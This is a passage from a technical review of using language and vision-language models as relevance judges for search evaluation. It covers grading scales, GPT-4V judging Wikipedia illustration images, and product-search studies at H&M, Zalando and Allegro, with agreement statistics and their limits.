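Most models gave a 1 or a 2 after the first kind of sentence. Yu and colleagues interpret the rarity of 3s as a failure to recognise meaning. But under the prompt's definitions, a passage on another subject with one sentence that answers the query deserves a 2, so only the 1s are clearly too low.

Higher grades are harder to justify for the other two versions, because neither adds any information. The empty sentence with the query's words raised some grades, most of all Gemma's, while Qwen's mostly stayed at 0. Repeating the query had a larger effect. Gemma gave a 3 to most of these irrelevant passages, whereas Mistral and Qwen were fairly robust. A system that returns texts stuffed with query words could therefore score higher with one judge but not with another.

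### Judging in pairs and by facts

Yu and colleagues also had the models choose the better of two passages with different human grades. They gave each pair to the model twice, reversing the order the second time, and counted contradictory answers as a tie. Between 24% and 45% of the pairs were ties, depending on the model and the year. When the two answers agreed, they were right 85% to 93% of the time.

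Negar Arabzadeh and Charles Clarke compared four ways for a model to judge passages, using the Deep Learning collections and a set of everyday questions called ANTIQUE. The model gave yes/no labels, gave grades with UMBRELA, chose between two passages, or checked a passage for "nuggets", short facts that a good answer should contain. According to Farzi's summary in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025), pairwise choices matched human labels best, while yes/no labels and grades reproduced the ranking of systems better.

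The two results are compatible. A pairwise test measures only whether the model can identify the better passage, so a model that rates every passage one level too high can still pass. Labels that reproduce the systems' ranking are more useful to a developer comparing search systems.

### The number of levels

Researchers had given models more choices than yes and no before UMBRELA. In *Beyond Yes and No* (2023), Honglei Zhuang and colleagues at Google offered intermediate labels, such as "somewhat relevant", to models that rank passages. This improved the rankings. The models were search systems, so the study doesn't show whether the same labels would agree better with human assessors.

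In a January 2026 study, *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues asked six models and twelve graduate students to rate the same 150 items on each of three scales, 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came from six general tests, including tests of sentence similarity, summary quality and toxic language. The average ratings of the models and the people agreed best on the 0 to 5 scale, less on 0 to 100 and least on 0 to 10.

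This is limited evidence about relevance labels, because none of the six tests was a search task and both groups could use fractions. A rater on the shortest scale could still answer 3.7, so Li and colleagues measured the effect of the range of numbers more than the effect of the number of levels. They also found that the best scale can differ from one test to another. Another of their results applies more readily to relevance labels. The same model's ratings on different scales were less consistent for open-ended questions of quality than for tasks with clearer criteria, which is a reason for caution when comparing a study that uses grades from 0 to 3 with one that uses scores out of 100.

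Fernandes and colleagues used only three levels and still found that the models overrated relevance. Four auditors and three language models judged 812 query-document pairs from the rules of Brazil's federal audit court. Kappa between the models and the auditors ranged from 0.32 to 0.53, depending on the model and prompt. The models' labels often ranked 15 search systems in almost the same order as the human labels did, with a tau above 0.90 for nDCG and reciprocal rank at position 10. They were less reliable for precision and recall, which ignore order within the top ten. A team that reports those two scores needs a stricter check of its judge than one that reports nDCG.

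Another way to restrain a generous judge is to state how often each grade should occur. The prompt used by Agichtein and colleagues gives these shares for the 2019 and 2020 collections: 64% of passages at grade 0, 17% at grade 1, 13% at grade 2 and 6% at grade 3. Their Claude judges received the same information and a few graded examples from other queries. Sonnet 5.5 still graded higher than NIST on average in each year from 2019 to 2022, by 0.11 to 0.34 of a level. Because the judges received the shares and the examples together, the effect of the shares alone can't be determined from these results.

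The method has two weaknesses. It requires knowing the shares in advance, and for 2019 and 2020 Agichtein and colleagues took them from NIST's labels for the same collections they were testing. The shares are also averages across queries. In one set of passages from 2020, the proportion of relevant passages ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the query, so a judge that kept to the average would label too many passages relevant for some queries and too few for others.

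## Images for Wikipedia sections: scores from 1 to 100 cut into three levels

In January 2024, in an early test of VLM judges for image search, Yang and Lin had models score images from 1 to 100, then converted the scores to three grades with a rule that fixed the share of each grade in advance. Without such a rule, a model's grades can depart from the expected shares even when the model is given them. Agreement with human assessors was low, partly because of the rule.

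### Choosing an illustration

The images come from the 2023 TREC track AToMiC (Authoring Tools for Multimedia Content Creation). Each query is a section of an English Wikipedia article that has no picture, and a system searches about 11 million images for one to illustrate it. *AToMiC* (2023), the paper that introduced the collection, counts an image as relevant if it "would be appropriate to attach to this section".

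In *TREC2023 AToMiC Overview* (Yang, Lassance and colleagues, 2023), assessors graded images as not relevant (0), relevant but not ideal (1) or good match (2). For one query, the "Diagnosis" section of the article on diabetes, the good matches included a photograph of a lancet and a blood glucose meter with an English caption, an image with a Polish caption about measuring blood sugar, and an image with no caption. Assessors could also accept an image that suited the whole article but not the particular section.

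NIST labelled many more section-image pairs than the 9,818 that Yang and Lin used. *Retrieval Evaluation for Long-Form and Knowledge-Intensive Image–Text Article Composition* (Yang, Lassance and colleagues, 2024) reports 24,728 labels for the same 74 topics, of which 832 are good matches (grade 2). The smaller set contains nearly all of these good matches, which make up about 8% of its pairs but only 3% of the full set. About 61% of the pairs in the smaller set have grade 0, and 31% have grade 1.

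In June 2024 the organisers also added 18 of the good matches to 14 Wikipedia articles, and by August editors had removed only one. But the organisers had picked these 18 by hand from the 832, so the result is weak evidence about a typical grade 2 image.

### The prompt and the quantile rule

The prompt contains the title and text of the page, followed by the title and text of the section. It tells the model to think carefully about which images best illustrate the section and lists three criteria:

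- the image should be significant in the topic's context and not mainly decorative;
- it should look like what it is meant to illustrate, whether or not it is authentic;
- textual information should almost always appear as text and not as an image.

The model then rates the image's overall relevance with a whole number from 1 to 100. The prompt doesn't define any point on the scale, so the model has no guidance on what separates a 60 from an 80. The prompt also doesn't mention that an image may suit the article as a whole, and it omits the image's caption, so the model judges the image from its pixels alone. Both omissions could have affected the labels.

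Yang and Lin used quantiles to convert the scores into NIST's three grades. Scores below the median became 0, scores between the median and the 75th percentile became 1, and scores above the 75th percentile became 2. They chose quantiles because models use the scale differently. With a fixed cutoff, such as 67, a model that tends to score high would place far more images above the cutoff than a model that tends to score low.

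Cutting the scores at the median and the 75th percentile fixes the share of each label, regardless of how good the images are. Suppose eight images score 12, 15, 18, 20, 22, 25, 30 and 40. The median is 21 and the 75th percentile is about 26, so four images get a 0, two get a 1 and two get a 2. If the judge scored every image 50 points higher, the labels would stay the same. Two images would get a 2 whether all eight were excellent or all eight were useless, as long as their scores differed.

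An image whose score equals the median or the 75th percentile gets a 1, so ties at either point enlarge the middle grade. In the published counts, the low, middle and high grades hold 42%, 45% and 13% of the images scored by GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model at the time, instead of the intended 50%, 25% and 25%. For LLaVA-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, the shares are 12%, 86% and 2%. More than half of its scores must have been tied at the two cut points, so it made little use of the 100-level scale.

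### Agreement with NIST's labels

Yang and Lin also tested a smaller LLaVA model and CLIPScore, an older automatic measure. CLIPScore is based on the similarity between an image vector and a text vector produced by CLIP, a model that places matching images and texts close together. CLIP accepts only 77 tokens (short pieces of text), so it received the page and section text without the instructions and could use only a small part of a long section.

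| Judge | Tau, nDCG@10 | Tau, MAP | Kappa, three grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.200 | 0.333 | −0.096 |
| LLaVA-7B | 0.400 | 0.483 | −0.003 |
| LLaVA-13B | 0.433 | 0.517 | 0.010 |
| GPT-4V | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.080 |

The tau values compare rankings of 16 runs, which form 120 pairs. For nDCG, GPT-4V's labels put 84 pairs in the same order as NIST's labels and 36 in the opposite order, which gives a tau of 0.40. LLaVA-13B's labels agreed with NIST's on two more pairs, too few to call it the better judge. Two unrelated rankings of 16 systems would have a tau between about −0.36 and 0.36 in 95% of cases, so GPT-4V's tau is only just outside the range of chance and CLIPScore's 0.200 is well inside it. Voorhees found a tau above 0.9 between rankings based on different human assessors' labels. The 16 runs should have been fairly easy to order, since their nDCG under NIST's labels ranges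 from 0.005 to 0.406.

LLaVA-13B's tau is surprisingly high for a judge that gave 86% of pairs the same label. The choice of pairs may have raised it. If Yang and Lin counted images outside the 9,818 pairs as non-relevant, as is usual, a system would have scored higher simply by returning images from a set that held nearly all the good matches. This is a guess, because they don't explain how they selected the pairs.

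The counts for GPT-4V cover 9,775 of the pairs:

| | GPT-4V gives 0 | GPT-4V gives 1 | GPT-4V gives 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST gives 0 | 2,716 | 2,570 | 657 | 5,943 |
| NIST gives 1 | 1,121 | 1,455 | 426 | 3,002 |
| NIST gives 2 | 227 | 376 | 227 | 830 |
| Total | 4,064 | 4,401 | 1,310 | 9,775 |

Of the 830 images that NIST considered good matches, GPT-4V labelled equal numbers 0 and 2. NIST considered half of the images that GPT-4V labelled 2 to be non-relevant.

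### Errors from the judge and errors from the rule

The quantile rule would prevent even a perfect judge from reaching a kappa of 1, because NIST's labels are divided among the three levels in different proportions. If one set of labels is split 50%, 25% and 25% and the other 61%, 31% and 8%, they can agree on at most 50 + 25 + 8 = 83% of pairs. Agreement by chance is 40%, so kappa can't exceed 0.72.

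A judge could reach 0.72 only by scoring some non-relevant images above related ones. A more realistic ceiling comes from a judge that orders all pairs exactly as NIST did, with every 0 below every 1 and every 1 below every 2. The rule then makes two kinds of mistake:

- The lowest 50% of pairs get a 0, but NIST's 0s extend to 61%, so 11% of pairs get a 1 when they should get a 0.
- The highest 25% get a 2, but NIST's 2s make up only the top 8%, so about 17% of pairs get a 2 when they should get a 1.

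Agreement falls to about 73%, and kappa to 0.54.

| Labels compared with NIST's | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Highest value that 50/25/25 shares allow | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Same order as NIST, 50/25/25 shares | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Same order as NIST, GPT-4V's actual shares | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4V as measured | 0.45 | 0.08 |

The conversion therefore lowers a perfect judge's kappa by almost half of the scale, but that can't explain a kappa of 0.08. Most of the remaining gap reflects how GPT-4V ordered the images. Some of it may come from the missing captions and the differences in instructions, or from inconsistency among NIST's assessors, which can't be detected from a single set of labels.

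The rule also makes the direction of the errors hard to interpret. It assigns too few 0s and too many 2s, so even the perfectly ordered judge would overrate 27% of pairs and underrate none. GPT-4V's labels are above NIST's for 3,653 pairs and below them for 1,724. This resembles the overrating found with text passages, but the labels can't show whether GPT-4V itself tends to overrate. The original scores might show this if somebody compared them with cutoffs chosen on a separate human-labelled sample.

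Reducing the grades to yes/no labels does little to improve agreement. Kappa calculated from the counts is 0.10 when grades 1 and 2 count as relevant, and 0.12 when only grade 2 does. Quadratic weighted kappa is 0.13. Parry and colleagues' human annotators also had a low kappa with four grades, but theirs rose clearly with two. GPT-4V's disagreements with NIST go beyond confusing neighbouring grades.

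Labels this weak also make it harder to tell systems apart. When only grade 2 counted as relevant, GPT-4V accepted 27% of the good matches and 12% of the other images. A true difference of 0.10 in precision between two systems would shrink to about 0.015 when measured with these labels, and random error over 74 topics can easily hide a difference that small. This error alone would be enough to reverse the order of many pairs of systems, and there is evidence that the judge also treated some systems differently from others.

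### The lean towards CLIP-based systems

Several of the 16 runs used CLIP to find images. Yang and Lin checked whether the model judges favoured these runs by comparing their average score with that of the other runs:

Relative Δ = 2 × (CLIP-based average − average of others) / (CLIP-based average + average of others) × 100%

A positive value means the CLIP-based runs scored higher. The measure ranges from −200 to 200, and dividing by the sum makes judges comparable even when their labels produce higher or lower scores overall.

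| Labels | Relative Δ, nDCG@10 | Relative Δ, MAP | CLIP-based average divided by the others', nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 114.7 | 120.5 | 3.7 |
| LLaVA-7B | 58.5 | 86.6 | 1.8 |
| LLaVA-13B | 55.8 | 83.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4V | 64.0 | 91.3 | 1.9 |
| NIST | −11.7 | −19.5 | 0.9 |

The CLIP-based runs averaged nearly twice the nDCG of the other runs under GPT-4V's labels, but about a tenth less under NIST's human labels. Yang and Lin call the bias of the LLaVA and GPT-4V judges "slight", which is true only in comparison with CLIPScore. A developer who relied on GPT-4V's labels would have concluded, contrary to the human labels, that CLIP-based search was far better for this task.

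Yang and Lin suggest that LLaVA and GPT-4V may favour these systems because both judges rely on CLIP's image features. LLaVA uses a CLIP image encoder, but OpenAI has not published GPT-4V's design, so the explanation is a conjecture for that model. If it is right, a judge could misinterpret an image in the same way as the search system and rate a wrong result as relevant.

Captions are another possible explanation. The judges and the organisers' CLIP runs saw only the images, while many of the competing runs searched captions, which can supply facts that the picture doesn't show. For example, a photograph may show a groundhog without revealing that it is Punxsutawney Phil, the animal at the centre of the Groundhog Day celebration. A caption-based system could find that photograph for the right section, but a judge without the caption might reject it. In an abstract in NIST's *Proceedings*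 (2023), Nguyen, Hendriksen and Yates report that their system struggled with image content alone and improved significantly with captions.

The human labels may be biased in the opposite direction. NIST's assessors told the organisers that images without English captions were hard to judge, and Yang and colleagues suspect that this led assessors to favour images that had them. Such a preference would help caption-based systems and could explain part of the gap between 64.0 and −11.7.

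Giving the judge the captions and grading the same runs again could help separate these explanations. If the lean disappeared, shared image features would be an unlikely cause. Another test would be to look at systems that search pixels without CLIP. The organisers' run with FLAVA, a different image-and-text model, is one example, but a single weak run isn't enough to decide between the explanations.

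The number of runs limits the finding in other ways. Yang and Lin don't list which runs they counted as CLIP-based, and the result under NIST's labels depends heavily on that choice. The published scores allow the calculation for several groupings:

| Runs counted as CLIP-based | Relative Δ, nDCG@10, NIST's labels |
|---|---|
| Four OpenCLIP baselines | −12.8 |
| The same four and the IRLab-Amsterdam run, which adapts CLIP | +17.2 |
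| The same four and three runs by the uogTr team, which also use CLIP | −35.6 |
| All eight | −9.7 |

The four baselines are different sizes of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Moving the IRLab-Amsterdam run, the best of the 16, from one group to the other changes the human figure by 30 points. The runs are also far from independent, because they came from three teams and the organisers, and one of the baselines combines all the others.

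Even so, every model judge gave the CLIP-based group a large advantage that the human labels did not. This contrast is harder to dismiss than any single value because all the judges graded the same runs. The 16 runs are good evidence that the model judges favor the CLIP-based group in this collection, but they can't establish how large that preference usually is or what causes it.

### Judges since GPT-4V

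Labelling with GPT-4V cost about $150, or 1.5 cents per pair. Yang and Lin used a version that OpenAI scheduled for shutdown in December 2024, so repeating the test would require another model.

Later judges have agreed better with people, though on other tasks. *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (Beňová, Gregor and Šimko, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.57 to 0.61 between OpenAI's o3 and individual annotators on whether a caption matches an image. *Advancing Relevance Measurement with Vision-Language Models for Web-Scale Search* (Wang, Whitworth and colleagues, 2026) describes Pinterest's judge, which was trained on human labels. It reads an image together with its accompanying text and picks one of five levels directly, so it needs no quantile rule. Both tasks differ from choosing an illustration for an encyclopedia, so the gain over GPT-4V can't be attributed to better models alone.

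Beňová and colleagues also cite Yang and Lin's study as having validated multimodal judges for image search. The study supports a weaker claim, that GPT-4V's labels carried some information about which systems were better. Ranking systems by those labels put three in ten pairs in the wrong order, and the labels were markedly biased towards one family of systems.

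## Product search with three-level labels, with and without the picture

The judges in the Wikipedia test saw images without captions, so the test couldn't measure what captions would have added. The effect of combining text and pictures is easier to study in product search, because a listing usually has both and a researcher can give a model the text alone or the two together. Two teams made this comparison in 2024, both with three-level labels. In both tests, GPT-4o agreed with people a little more often when it saw the picture, but in one of them a smaller model did clearly worse with the picture.

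### Five models and three catalogues

Terragni and colleagues, from the search company Objective, collected 1,120 search results from the clothing shop H&M, 2,210 from a seller of hotel supplies, and 1,713 from a social network where people look for design assets. Two trained annotators graded every result from 0 to 2, using both text and pictures. For the query "v-neck white tee", a white V-neck T-shirt got a 2 and a strap top got a 0. Another product got a 1 because its text mentioned a white T-shirt but its picture showed black stripes, which a judge given only the text can't detect.

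The table gives Cohen's kappa between each model and one of the annotators, first with pictures and then with text only.

| Judge | Fashion | Hotel supplies | Design | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.613 / 0.606 | 0.627 / 0.582 | 0.404 / 0.331 | 0.548 / 0.506 |
| GPT-4V | 0.503 / 0.498 | 0.620 / 0.596 | 0.320 / 0.317 | 0.481 / 0.471 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.441 / 0.387 | 0.634 / 0.638 | 0.351 / 0.381 | 0.475 / 0.469 |
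| GPT-4o-mini | 0.424 / 0.382 | 0.506 / 0.565 | 0.294 / 0.299 | 0.408 / 0.415 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.371 / 0.431 | 0.471 / 0.560 | 0.260 / 0.309 | 0.368 / 0.433 |
| Other human annotator | 0.680 | 0.641 | 0.447 | 0.589 |

Adding the picture raised kappa in 8 of the 15 comparisons and lowered it in 7. Terragni and colleagues say that GPT-4V and Sonnet, like GPT-4o, benefit from pictures, but GPT-4V's average gain is only 0.010 and Sonnet's is 0.006. At these sample sizes, a single kappa has a margin of error of roughly ±0.03 to 0.04, so such small gains are weak evidence of a benefit. GPT-4o's gains on hotel supplies and design, and Haiku's losses on all three datasets, are harder to explain by chance.

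The dataset affected agreement much more than the picture did. With pictures, GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.627 on hotel supplies to 0.404 on design, and agreement between the two people fell by nearly as much. Without pictures, Sonnet's kappa on hotel supplies was within 0.003 of the agreement between the two people.

Surprisingly, GPT-4o gained almost nothing from the pictures on fashion, where looks matter. The H&M listings have 33 text fields on average, with only one empty, and these may already state the colour, pattern and cut. In the hotel catalogue, about 8 of 17 fields are empty, which leaves more for a picture to add.

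Because of Haiku's losses, Terragni and colleagues examined 31 of its labels that contradicted both annotators, and sorted the errors using the explanation Haiku gave with each label. In 17 cases Haiku had misidentified the product type, although their example is about material. Haiku accepted a linen dressing gown for "pure cotton dressing gown" because linen is also a natural fibre. Another 7 errors came from wrong assumptions, such as confusing the name of a bra brand with the "band" in "hairband". In the last 7, Haiku misread a print or pattern. In one case, it rejected a children's top for the query "h&m kids unicorn printed t-shirt" because it couldn't find the unicorn.

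These counts don't explain why pictures lowered Haiku's agreement, because Haiku could have made most of the other 24 errors from the text alone. Products that Haiku graded correctly from text but incorrectly with the picture would be more useful cases. Terragni and colleagues also tried Haiku with pictures and no text, and its best kappa was 0.1, so it got very little from the images.

Pictures were a small part of GPT-4o's input cost. At August 2024 prices, the input for judging a million results cost about $4,900, of which $425 was for images. Images cost the same with GPT-4o-mini, but a similar amount of text would have cost only about $130. Adding pictures would therefore have roughly quadrupled the smaller model's input cost, and its average kappa was slightly lower with them.

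### Discouraging the middle grade

Terragni and colleagues added the instruction to use grade 1 rarely because the models gave too many 1s in early trials. Agreement with the annotators improved.

The wording of grade 0 may have caused some of the trouble. The prompt reserves 0 for results that are "not related to the query at all", but the H&M annotators' guidelines are much stricter. Under them, a yellow jacket gets a 0 for the query "yellow raincoat" because the category is wrong, and only a near miss on a feature, such as an orange raincoat, gets a 1. A model that follows the prompt literally is likely to give the yellow jacket a 1, because the jacket is related to the query. A better definition of 0 would have addressed this.

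Discouraging a grade reduces its use for correct cases as well as incorrect ones. In the invented example of 100 images from the discussion of kappa, the judge gave 34 images a 1, and the human agreed on only 12 of them. Suppose that a stricter prompt moves 17 of the 34 down to 0:

| Images moved from 1 to 0 | Agreement | Kappa | Human 1s that the judge still grades 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 0.47 | 12 of 20 |
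| Half of each group (9 human 0s, 6 human 1s, 2 human 2s) | 70% | 0.46 | 6 of 20 |
| Mostly mistakes (12 human 0s, 4 human 1s, 1 human 2) | 75% | 0.55 | 8 of 20 |

If the prompt makes the model change its 1s to other labels indiscriminately, raw agreement rises but kappa doesn't, because chance agreement rises too. Kappa improves only if the model changes mainly the doubtful ones. In both cases the judge identifies fewer of the partial matches, and the three-level scale becomes more like a yes/no label.

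Moving 1s to 0 makes no difference to a team that counts only grade 2 as relevant, but it matters to a team that uses nDCG, because an acceptable substitute then adds no more to a search system's score than a useless result. The prompt also has no instruction on whether a borderline product should go down to 0 or up to 2. Terragni and colleagues report kappa but not how often each model used each grade, so the size of these effects in their data is unknown.

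### A prompt tuned to one catalogue

Terragni and colleagues also shortened and refined the text-only prompt for Haiku on hotel supplies, which raised its kappa from 0.560 to 0.640. That is about the same as the agreement between the two people, and higher than the kappa of any larger model in the table. But they tuned and tested the prompt on the same dataset, so kappa would probably be lower on new queries. The refined prompt didn't help GPT-4V, which stayed at about 0.54.

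They then used the prompt on the design dataset and report that Haiku's kappa fell from 0.431 to 0.333, which they describe as overfitting. Their own results don't clearly support this, because they list 0.431 as Haiku's text-only kappa for fashion and 0.309 as its kappa for design. If 0.309 is the right baseline, the tuned prompt did slightly better on design. The safer conclusion is that the prompt raised kappa a lot on one catalogue and little or not at all on the other.

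Asking for explanations also raised Haiku's kappa, from 0.36 to 0.40. People who disagreed with a model's grade often accepted it after reading the explanation. The explanation may have contained something they had missed, or it may have anchored them, as UMBRELA's grades probably did with some of NIST's assessors. A team that wants to measure agreement should collect the human labels before people see the model's grades or explanations.

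### Zalando's guidelines for each query

*Retrieve, Annotate, Evaluate, Repeat* (Hosseini, Kober and colleagues, 2024) describes an approach at Zalando, an online fashion shop, in which a language model writes a separate guideline for each query before any labelling starts. A single prompt would have to cover every kind of query, and its author can't foresee them all.

The system works in four steps:

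1. The model lists what the query asks for and how important each requirement is. For "women's long sleeve t-shirt with green stripes", the department, sleeve length and product type are essential, while the pattern only has to be close.
2. From this list, the model writes a definition of each label for that query. Here "highly relevant" means a women's long-sleeved T-shirt with green stripes. "Acceptable substitute" covers a similar pattern, such as stripes in another shade of green. "Irrelevant" covers men's T-shirts, short sleeves and shirts without stripes.
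3. The system collects the product's text and its picture. Either a vision model first describes the picture in words, or the judge receives the picture itself.
4. The judge writes out its reasoning and picks one of the three labels.

The system stores the guidelines and reuses them, so two search engines that return the same product for the same query get the same treatment. But one misunderstanding can affect every label for a query. For "miniature winter jackets for kids", the judge didn't recognise Mini A Ture as a children's clothing brand, and treated "miniature" as a requirement that children's sizes met. If such a mistake gets into the guideline, labelling more products for that query won't average it out.

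Zalando's staff had written the guidelines for human annotators, and some of the rules came from the business. For example, if the query names a brand, every product from another brand is irrelevant, however similar it looks. Hosseini and colleagues chose three levels rather than a finer scale to make the annotators' work easier, which they hoped would improve agreement.

### What the picture and the guidelines added

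The test used 500 English and 500 German queries from a year of customer searches. For each query, the team took 15 products from the top of the results and 5 at random from rank 500 or lower, which gave 10,000 query-product pairs per language. Two native speakers labelled every pair, and a third person decided when they disagreed. The table shows how often GPT-4o's label matched the human majority, in English and then in German.

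| What GPT-4o received | With guidelines for each query | With one general guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Product text | 62.8% / 61.4% | 57.6% / 52.2% |
| Text and a written description of the picture | 64.3% / 63.1% | 58.7% / 53.4% |
| Text and the picture | 65.6% / 64.7% | 61.6% / 59.9% |

The picture added 2.8 points in English and 3.3 in German when the judge had the query guidelines, and 4.0 and 7.7 when it had only the general guideline. The query guidelines also helped most when the judge had no picture. The benefits of the two seem to overlap, perhaps because a clear list of requirements helps the judge find the relevant details in the product text.

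When the judge had the query guidelines, a written description gave about half the benefit of the picture. The vision model describes the product without knowing what the customer asked for, so it may leave out the detail that decides the label. Using the description also cost more, at about €92 per language compared with €72 for showing the picture directly.

These percentages are not corrected for chance, so they can't be compared with the kappas reported by Terragni and colleagues. The products from rank 500 and below were probably easy to reject in most cases, which would raise every figure in the table.

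Hosseini and colleagues consider the judge to be on a par with people, because the two annotators agreed with each other on only 60.2% of the English pairs and 60.5% of the German ones. This comparison somewhat favors the model, because they compared it with a majority vote, which is more dependable than one person's label, but compared each annotator with another individual. GPT-4o with pictures agreed with the two annotators separately on 66.0% and 58.2% of the English pairs and 63.1% and 62.0% of the German ones. These average 62.1% and 62.6%, which reduces its lead over human agreement from about 5 points to 2. The model still does well by this measure, although matching inconsistent annotators is a modest standard.

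Agreement depended heavily on the query. For "Nike Air Max 95", people agreed with each other on 95% of products, and GPT-4o agreed with them on 98%. For "smart casual shoes", the figures were 12% and 24%. Some people accepted nearly any shoe, while GPT-4o rejected any that looked too much like a sneaker or wasn't close to black or brown.

### Different mistakes by people and models

The model and the human majority chose opposite ends of the scale, one "highly relevant" and the other "irrelevant", for 2,971 pairs, or about 15% of the total. The team examined a fifth of these by hand and judged that only the people were wrong in 50% of the cases, only the model in 31%, and both in 19%. Where both were wrong, the correct label must be "acceptable substitute", the only one left on the scale.

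The model was often too strict. When a query asked for black Levi's jeans with holes, it rejected a grey pair with holes, which the team considered an acceptable substitute. It also misread names, taking the brand On Vacation literally and treating Nike's Tech Fleece range as a request for a material. It translated the German "Unterziehhose", a legging worn under sports shorts, as "underpants". Mistakes in reading pictures were rare. Most involved either shoes photographed at an angle, which made low sneakers look like high-tops, or photographs of a person wearing the product.

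People made mistakes that the model almost never made, and only people made errors by being too lenient. They labelled Lee jeans as highly relevant to a query for Levi's, Adidas Sambas to a query for Stan Smiths, and Nike shirts to a query for Nike shoes. These labels broke rules that the guidelines spelled out with examples, and Hosseini and colleagues suspect fatigue was the cause.

UMBRELA mostly erred the other way, by overrating. Zalando's judge had explicit rules on brands and categories, which may have made it stricter, and the annotators here were crowd workers rather than NIST assessors. The sample contains only extreme disagreements, so it can't show whether the model was stricter across all 20,000 pairs. The review also wasn't independent, because the team that built the judge decided which labels were wrong.

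The human labels cost €30,000, or €1.50 per pair, and the main round took about three weeks. GPT-4o with pictures and query guidelines needed about 10 minutes and €72 for each language, or less than a cent per pair. Hosseini and colleagues recommend using the model for most labels and people for the harder cases.

Zalando has since used the system before launches in Luxembourg, Portugal and Greece, where it had no customer data yet. *Search Quality Assurance with AI as a Judge* (Ruangyam, 2026) describes a version that scores products from 0 to 4 using product data and pictures. A run covers 1,500 groups of similar queries with 25 results each, takes three to five hours and costs about $250. In the Portuguese test, searches for tracksuits averaged 1.2 out of 4 because the results contained no tracksuits. Searches for sneakers did poorly because the system didn't recognise the local word "ténis".

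For this purpose, a judge doesn't have to label every product correctly, because a fault that ruins a whole group of queries lowers the average even if some labels are wrong. The evidence is weaker for fine comparisons between two good search systems. The 2024 test measured agreement on three levels, and Ruangyam gives no new agreement figures for the five-level scale.

### Do newer models look at the picture?

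The models in both 2024 tests are now old, and better vision might make pictures more useful. *EcomEval* (Xie, Liew and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on 37 shopping tasks, mostly drawn from real use at the online marketplace Shopee. In one task, the models judge how similar two products are from their titles and pictures. In another, they judge whether a product suits a search. GPT-4.1 compared each answer with a reference answer and gave it 0 to 3 points, which experts then checked. The scores below are those points converted to a scale of 100, so they aren't percentages of correct labels.

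| Model | Product similarity | Search relevance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.0 | 68.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.4 | 70.8 |
| GPT-5 | 62.2 | 71.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.0 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.1 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 64.0 | 53.3 |

As a group, the commercial models did worst on similarity among the eight picture tasks. Xie and colleagues found that models tended to overestimate similarity because they compared the titles and overlooked small differences in the pictures. The striped T-shirt poses the same problem for a search judge, since the title fits and only the picture shows what is wrong. But *EcomEval* didn't repeat the task without pictures, so its results don't show how much the models used them.

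*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested judges with and without the picture, but on a different task, choosing the better of two answers to a question about an image. On one benchmark, GPT-4o's choices matched people's 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. Across six models and two benchmarks, the image never raised agreement by more than about 4 points, and for two models it slightly lowered agreement on one benchmark.

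Failure to see what is in the image doesn't fully explain this. In one example, the judge compared two answers to a question about the name of a park, which the image didn't show. It preferred a detailed but false answer that gave a name supposedly read from a bench, even though, when asked the question directly, it replied that the name couldn't be determined. Zou and colleagues improved agreement by having the judge correct both answers against the image before comparing them. A shop could similarly have its judge check the title against the photograph before grading, but none of these studies tested that on search results.

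A picture can also change a label without making it better. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) tested judges on figurative and literal sentences, first with text alone and then with an image that showed the right meaning. For six judges, fewer than 40% of the labels that changed moved towards the meaning in the image. Counting changed labels is therefore not a reliable way to show that a judge uses pictures.

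The closest recent evidence from real search comes from Pinterest. Wang and colleagues compared an image-reading judge, based on Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters, with an older text model that received machine-written captions in place of images. The image-reading judge agreed exactly with human labels on Pinterest's five-level scale 82.9% of the time, compared with 80.8% for the text model. Its weighted kappa was 0.507, compared with 0.429. The gain is in the same direction as at Zalando, but the two judges are different models of different sizes, so the images may account for only part of it.

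Replacing pictures with descriptions is still common. In *MIPR* (2026), a test collection of 30,731 products, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described each product's image, and the judges read these descriptions when labelling. This saves work when many queries share the same products. Zalando's results suggest that it also loses some of the benefit of using pictures, although a newer model may write more complete descriptions than GPT-4o did.

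How much a judge loses without the picture should depend on what the customer asks for. *LORE* (2025), which describes a relevance model for shop search, distinguishes attributes that often require the image, such as colour, style and material, from brand, price and year, for which text is usually enough. Pictures would therefore add little in a test of mostly brand queries, even if the judge read them perfectly. More pictures don't always help. In an *EcomMMMU* (2025) example of a search for sugar-free pudding, the images included product details that a careful shopper could read but models struggled to use.

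Allegro's *Automating Search Relevance Assessment at Scale with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a judge at the Polish marketplace that reads only the query and product names, not the pictures. The judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.94 for exact matches but 0.51 for "highly substitutable" products and 0.33 for "substitutable" ones. The 0.94 is only slightly above the 0.90 that a judge would have scored by labeling every pair an exact match, since about 82% of the test pairs were exact matches.

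Allegro plans to add images for fashion and home design, where customers search for things like a "boho dress". Pictures should help a judge assess style, but a judge can't tell from them what counts as a substitute. Under Allegro's rules, a phone case from another manufacturer is an exact match, but a printer toner from another manufacturer is only highly substitutable.

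## Medical cases with yes/no labels, and the effect of rare relevant items

Most pairs in Allegro's test were exact matches, so a judge could score well by accepting everything. In medical literature search, by contrast, almost every article is irrelevant to a given patient, so a judge that rejects everything is nearly always right. In 2025 Pires and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that reads text and images, to make more than half a million yes/no decisions about whether an article was relevant to a patient. They had first tested it on 202 pairs, with a kappa of 0.60. Because about half of those pairs were relevant, that kappa gives little idea of how many of the new "relevant" labels are right.

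### A patient case as the query

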